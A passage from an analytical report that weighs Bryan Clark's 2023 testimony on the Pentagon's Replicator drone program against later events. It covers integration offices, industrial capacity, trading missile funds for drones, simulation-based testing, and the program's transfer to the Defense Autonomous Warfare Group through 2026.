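- Appoint more software managers to own the interfaces and oversee the companies that use them.

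Three existing offices would share the work. The assistant secretary for mission capabilities would take on the commanders' problems and the analysis. The Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Officer (CDAO) would lead on software, and the executive director for acquisition integration and interoperability would make the first purchases. Patt and Clark had earlier preferred a single Innovation Office with its own money and authority.

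Managers with money could have paid for links that no service wanted to fund, which would probably have saved time in the long run. They probably would not have sped up Replicator within its two years, because the department would have had to appoint them and find their budgets while it was already choosing vehicles, and Senate appropriators tended to resist funds controlled by the secretary's staff. Sharing the process among three offices might also have created more places for a program to get stuck. A single office would have had clearer responsibility, but Congress and the services might have fought harder against it.

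Clark suggested that some of the money could come from a Senate appropriations provision that would consolidate JADC2 funding for the CDAO. This was probably the plan Inside Defense reported, under which the Pentagon would fold the Joint Fires Network, a project promoted by the head of INDOPACOM, into the longer-term JADC2 effort. If so, it was an odd choice, because Clark wanted to put commanders' immediate problems ahead of long-term programs.

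### Section 904 and the swarm software

Clark took his three-office arrangement from Section 904 of the Senate's defense bill for fiscal 2024. The section's title, in the Senate Armed Services Committee's *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2024* (2023), refers to the roles and responsibilities of the secretary's offices for JADC2. The defense act became law on 22 December 2023, and the U.S. Congress's *FY2024 NDAA, Title XV, Subtitle C* (2023) also created a council to oversee policy on data and AI. Congress kept at least one of the Senate's other proposals for reorganizing the Pentagon. Section 921 of the Senate bill proposed a Joint Energetics Transition Office, for explosives and similar materials, and the compromise between the House and Senate created it, according to Defense One (2023).

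It is less clear whether Section 904 survived, or whether the final law gave the work to the three offices Clark named. The compromise did make DIU's director a principal staff assistant to the secretary of defense, which strengthened an office Clark thought unsuited to integration.

The law did not settle who was in charge. The Air & Space Forces Association's *Optimizing the Management Structure for the Development of CJADC2* (a later name for JADC2) questions whether the CDAO had enough power to combine the services' very different programs. It cites an April 2025 Government Accountability Office report that found the effort still lacked a framework to guide investment across the department. This supports Clark's view that the Pentagon needed someone to manage integration, but casts doubt on one of the offices he wanted to do it. The House Armed Services Committee's *SPEED Act* (2025)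 proposed a "Mission Engineering and Integration Activity", which, judging by its name, resembles what Clark had asked for two years earlier.

Replicator moved toward Clark's position with its second group of systems, which Hicks approved in the summer of 2024 and the Pentagon announced that November. According to Hicks and Sherman, this group emphasized software for communications, command and control, and "collaborative autonomy", which allows different kinds of drones to work together as a swarm. Any office that nominated another vehicle had to find the money for it, but Hicks exempted the connecting software. That dealt with part of Clark's third function, and it was sensible because no single service had much reason to pay for software that would benefit all of them.

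The software came late, however. By November 2024 Replicator was 15 months old and had at most nine months left. Clark's process would have tested the connections before the Pentagon bought vehicles in quantity, but the contractors now had to connect many vehicles that it had already chosen. Even with software to coordinate a swarm, the drones would still need links to the older ships, aircraft and headquarters that were supposed to act on what they found.

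## Production, money and testing, and what happened by 2026

Connecting the drones would matter little if only a few of them arrived, and in 2023 Clark doubted that the Pentagon could get thousands in time. In the testimony and the later answers to McCormick, he made four claims that can be compared with what happened:

- There was "little evidence" that the Pentagon and its suppliers could field thousands of militarily useful uncrewed systems within two years.
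- Industry lacked the capacity because the Pentagon had bought too few drones to justify building it.
- Two or three prototyping events a year would be too few.
- DIU had not planned how to support the new vehicles once units received them.

### Orders and factories

Clark blamed the Pentagon's "anemic procurement" for the shortage of factories. Most companies had not expanded, and those that invested had lost money or left the business. When Representative Dale Strong asked at the House Armed Services Committee hearing whether industry was ready to scale up, Clark answered "not yet". Companies were waiting for orders before building factories, but Replicator's schedule depended on those factories being ready.

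Hicks announced Replicator in August 2023, but Congress did not pass that year's defense budget until March 2024. A company that waited for the money had only 17 months to expand its factory and deliver.

Many of the parts came from China. An industry association told the subcommittee that Chinese drones made up more than 90 percent of the consumer market, and Greenwalt had spoken to American manufacturers who depended on parts from outside the United States and its allies. Clark wanted the Pentagon to work out which components came from China and how risky each one was. He thought it would probably have to accept Chinese batteries. That is practical in peacetime, but a war would presumably cut off the batteries just as American forces needed to replace their losses.

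Clark expected steady orders for larger drones, closer in size to the Turkish TB2 than to a hobby model, to create a stable American market. Greenwalt thought the Pentagon's demand would not be enough and that companies would also have to export, which American export controls made harder. Australian officials had told Clark they were worried about lending their Ghost Bat drone to the US military, because the rules might stop Australia from getting it back once the Americans had modified it.

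Replicator's secrecy probably weakened the signal to industry. Hicks chose the first systems in December 2023 but named none until May 2024, partly to keep the details from China. Hicks and Sherman write that the delay also came from an oversight, since DIU lacked authority to classify information and another office had to write the rules. They acknowledge that the silence was hard on technology companies, which needed to show investors results.

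Still, Replicator had plenty of willing suppliers. *Pentagon begins awarding contracts for next round of Replicator* (Albon, 2024) reported contracts for 30 hardware and software efforts by August 2024. In November the Pentagon said it had considered more than 500 companies and chosen more than 30, three-quarters of them from outside the traditional defense industry. But Clark's doubt was about how many drones these companies could build, which the figures don't measure.

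### Paying with missiles

Representative Mike Gallagher, who chaired the hearing, feared that the Pentagon would pay for Replicator out of its missile budget. Clark agreed this was a real danger. When officials need money quickly, they look for purchasing accounts that are not fully committed, and these often include munitions accounts. He told Gallagher that the country needed both missiles and drones and should not cut one to pay for the other.

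Later in the hearing, Representative Ro Khanna asked what Clark would prioritize if money was short. Clark now said the Pentagon should get the drone programs running even if that meant cutting into munitions. He said giving up "three or four or five or six additional missiles" might be worthwhile as a hedge against an invasion of Taiwan. In his last answer, on how to stop such an invasion, he again asked for money for both drones and munitions.

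The answers can be reconciled if the first describes the budget Clark wanted and the second describes what he would do without it. But that reconciliation works only if the trade is small. If a missile costs $3 million, giving up six would free $18 million, less than 4 percent of the $500 million the Pentagon planned to spend on Replicator in a year. Covering the whole year would take about 167 missiles, and Clark's own plan for Taiwan needed missiles to sink the ships that the drones had delayed. The trade he described was reasonable, but it could not have paid for Replicator.

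Scharre opposed taking the money from missiles. He proposed cutting ground forces and older short-range combat aircraft, which would matter less in a war with China. He added that munitions funding had varied so much from year to year that manufacturers were struggling to expand. Clark saw much the same problem in the drone industry, and it is a reason to avoid even a small cut to the missile budget. But cutting Army units or aircraft would have been slow and politically difficult, and Replicator needed its money within months.

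The Pentagon eventually found another source of money. According to Hicks and Sherman, Hicks assured Gallagher that trading one priority for another had never been an option. Her staff looked for less important programs that were behind on their spending and had money to spare. Senate appropriators took back that money and put it into the 2024 defense budget for Replicator. Outsiders cannot easily check this because the Pentagon and Congress agreed not to identify the budget lines that received the money.

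### Testing, and the precedent of the armored trucks

Clark was more hopeful in his written answers after the hearing. McCormick asked whether the Pentagon could fully test thousands of drones and establish their safety within two years. Clark said yes, although he thought testing might be the hardest part of fielding them. Replicator's premise was that tactics would keep changing, so a drone that passed a test in one role might soon be used in another.

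His solution was to do most of the testing by simulation:

1. The manufacturer builds a digital model of the drone while developing the real one.
2. The program office runs the model through many missions, alongside models of other equipment.
3. The results show where the model is least certain.
4. Testers try the real drone in those conditions and use the results to check the model.

For example, four kinds of drone, five levels of jamming and five sea states make 100 combinations. Testers could simulate all of them and try perhaps ten at sea. The savings could be large, but a simulation is only useful for the conditions its designers include, and they might not include an unfamiliar Chinese jammer. Clark cited a Pentagon testing plan and an instruction on digital engineering, both from 2023, but gave no example of a drone fleet that the Pentagon had tested this way.

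Simulation might also have eased Clark's worry about the pace of prototyping. With two events a year, a two-year program gets four attempts, and a team that finds a fault waits six months to test a fix. Scharre noted that armies at war go through this cycle in weeks or months. Hicks and Sherman report that the first units had finished training on their new equipment by August 2024, and that INDOPACOM was using Replicator in live exercises by December 2025. They do not say how often anyone tested new combinations, so it is hard to tell whether the pace improved.

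Clark cited the mine-resistant trucks the Pentagon had sent to Iraq as evidence that it could move quickly. The precedent is a good one in some ways. Hicks and Sherman quote a 2009 Government Accountability Office review that attributed the trucks' success to proven technology, minimal requirements, and building, testing and fielding them at the same time. Clark recommended a very similar approach for Replicator. Casualties in the trucks were also about 75 percent lower than in the Humvees they replaced.

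But Hicks and Sherman regard the ready-made trucks as an exception. The Marine Corps's former program manager thought most programs could not expect such a large budget or "consistent support from the highest level". Replicator had Hicks's support until she left office in January 2025, seven months before the deadline, and its budget was never close to unlimited.

More important for Clark's argument, a mine-resistant truck protects its passengers as soon as it arrives, whether or not it can exchange data with other trucks. Clark wanted drones that would work as part of a larger force, and the trucks are no guide to how quickly the Pentagon can test that ability.

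Clark was optimistic about testing but still had doubts about production. Even an excellent way to test thousands of drones would not have ensured that the Pentagon could get that many.

### Replicator's two years

Most of the dates below come from Hicks and Sherman.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| December 2023 | Hicks approves the first group of systems |
| March 2024 | Congress passes the 2024 defense budget, with more than $200 million for Replicator |
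| May 2024 | The Pentagon announces some of the first systems, and deliveries begin within weeks |
| Summer 2024 | Hicks approves the second group |
| January 2025 | Hicks says Replicator is "on track", then leaves office |
| June 2025 | "Hundreds" of systems delivered and thousands more on contract, according to a former DIU official |
| August 2025 | The 24 months end |
| September 2025 | *The Wall Street Journal* reports that Replicator 1 has moved to a new organization |

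The official who gave the June figure was probably T.S. Allen, who as a former director of Replicator 1 would have been in a position to know it. The Brookings Institution's *Replicator and Beyond* (2025) lists Allen as a speaker at an event that August.

The figure of "hundreds" makes success by the deadline unlikely. "Multiple thousands" means at least 2,000, and "hundreds" means fewer than 1,000, so the Pentagon would have had to deliver more than 1,000 systems in less than three months, after delivering fewer than that in the previous 13 months. This is not impossible, since production often speeds up and the drones were "still rolling off the assembly line" when the official left. In testimony to Congress in 2025, Secretary of Defense Pete Hegseth praised "enormous strides toward" fielding multiple thousands, which suggests that the Pentagon had not yet fielded that many.

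Hicks and Sherman say they do not know whether industry met the target, and that it may have done so since. Later deliveries would still be useful to INDOPACOM, but they would not change whether the target was met within two years, which is what Clark doubted.

The reasons for any shortfall are less clear. The *Journal* cited "delays" as one reason for moving the program, but Hicks and Sherman, who had left by then, do not explain the delays or describe any technical failures. Defense One's *The Pentagon's $54 billion bet on autonomous warfare* (2026), a commentary, describes Replicator as "limping along" by 2025, with critics in Congress, no permanent home and no steady funding. Hicks chose not to set up a Replicator office, which helped her win over the Senate but may have left the program with few defenders after she left.

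Money came late. Congress passed the 2024 budget six months into the fiscal year. It listed far less for Replicator than Hicks had predicted earlier that month, according to *Replicator gets $200 million in newly released defense spending bill* (Albon, 2024). Hicks and Sherman say the true total was higher and that the Pentagon and Congress agreed to disclose only part of it. For 2025, Congress passed no regular defense budget and largely froze spending at the previous year's levels. In April 2025 Senator Roger Wicker, who chaired the Senate Armed Services Committee, wrote that Replicator had spent $500 million, half of the planned total, with four months to go. A law passed that July included another $500 million for attritable autonomous systems, too late to make much difference by August.

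Clark's forecast was probably right, but the record does not show that he was right about the cause, because either weak industrial capacity or late budgets would explain slow deliveries.

### The Defense Autonomous Warfare Group

Replicator 1 went to the Defense Autonomous Warfare Group (DAWG), a new division of Special Operations Command. Replicator 2 went to a separate counter-drone task force, which announced its first purchase under that name in January 2026.

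Defense One reports that the Pentagon dissolved Replicator in late 2025, and Breaking Defense (2026) calls DAWG its replacement. Hicks and Sherman, who have an obvious interest in Replicator's legacy, emphasize continuity and quote the head of INDOPACOM as saying in December 2025 that it was "very much alive". The two accounts are compatible, because the Pentagon could close the initiative and keep buying and using its drones.

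DAWG began with less money than Replicator. It received $225.9 million for fiscal 2026, and then the Pentagon requested up to $54.6 billion for fiscal 2027, about 240 times as much, according to DefenseScoop (2026). This was not all for buying drones. A Pentagon official told Task & Purpose that $53.6 billion would cover all of the department's uncrewed efforts, including training and maintenance. Oliverio (2026), in *Pentagon needs $50B for mass drone production, Hegseth says*, gives the breakdown:

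| Purpose | Request | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Buying uncrewed systems | $16.9 billion | 32% |
| Defenses against drones | $14.4 billion | 27% |
| Supplying forces under attack | $13.5 billion | 25% |
| Collaborative autonomy | $4.5 billion | 8% |
| Institutional systems and personnel | $4.3 billion | 8% |

Clark would probably have considered collaborative autonomy the most neglected item, and the request for it alone was more than four times Replicator's planned two-year budget.

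Congress had not agreed to most of this by the autumn of 2026. Breaking Defense reported that most of the money depended on reconciliation, a procedure that lets the Senate pass certain budget bills by a simple majority. The House Appropriations Committee included only $1 billion for DAWG in its regular defense bill. In early September, the Congressional Research Service (2026) noted that Congress had not passed the annual defense authorization act either. On 14 October, Hegseth was still asking for about $50 billion through reconciliation. Oliverio cautions that this may not be the same money as the $53.6 billion.

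Hegseth described the $50 billion as a one-time investment. The Senate Appropriations Committee's *Explanatory Statement for the Department of Defense Appropriations Bill, 2027* argues that progress on drones, among other things, needs steady increases and will not come from "one-time infusions of cash alone". Clark's account of the industry supports that argument. A company that built a factory for one very large order could be left with it idle, in much the same position as the investors Clark said had lost money before.

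By then Hegseth expected the Pentagon to be handling hundreds of thousands of one-way attack drones in 2026 and millions in later years. In December 2025 the Army had announced a $1 billion plan to buy about 340,000 small drones over two years, or roughly $2,900 each. Replicator's planned budget, also $1 billion, would have come to about $330,000 each for 3,000 systems. If the Army succeeds, it will show that industry can mass-produce cheap, small drones, but it will be weaker evidence about the larger ones that Clark thought the Pentagon should encourage companies to make.

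Long-term support was still taking shape three years after Replicator began. *U.S. creates new Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026) reports that in September 2026 Hegseth announced new career specialties in every service for operating autonomous systems. The planned Autonomous Warfare Command is supposed to bring buying and operating drones together, and the Pentagon hopes to establish it by October 2027 if Congress passes the necessary legislation. Until then, DIU's director and a senior enlisted Navy SEAL are leading a preparatory team. Hegseth did not explain what would happen to DAWG. He said the lesson of Ukraine was the need for a system that "maximizes the ability to adapt", which is close to what Clark told Congress in 2023.

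### Clark after the hearing

Clark's own verdict on Replicator's results is harder to find. He and Patt were due to discuss it with Aditi Kumar, DIU's deputy director, at a public event on 12 December 2024. In its announcement of the event, the Hudson Institute (2024) credits Replicator 1 with giving American operators "numerous aerial and naval drones", but this is not necessarily Clark's opinion. Clark also appeared on The Drone Ultimatum podcast in February 2025, in the episode *Unmanned Surface Vessels, Drone Swarms, & Deterring China* (2025). The published list of topics includes American drone production, but not what he said about it.

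Clark's answers to McCormick are a better guide to how his views developed after the hearing. But they date from 2024, when Replicator still had months to run, and contain no judgment on whether it met its target.
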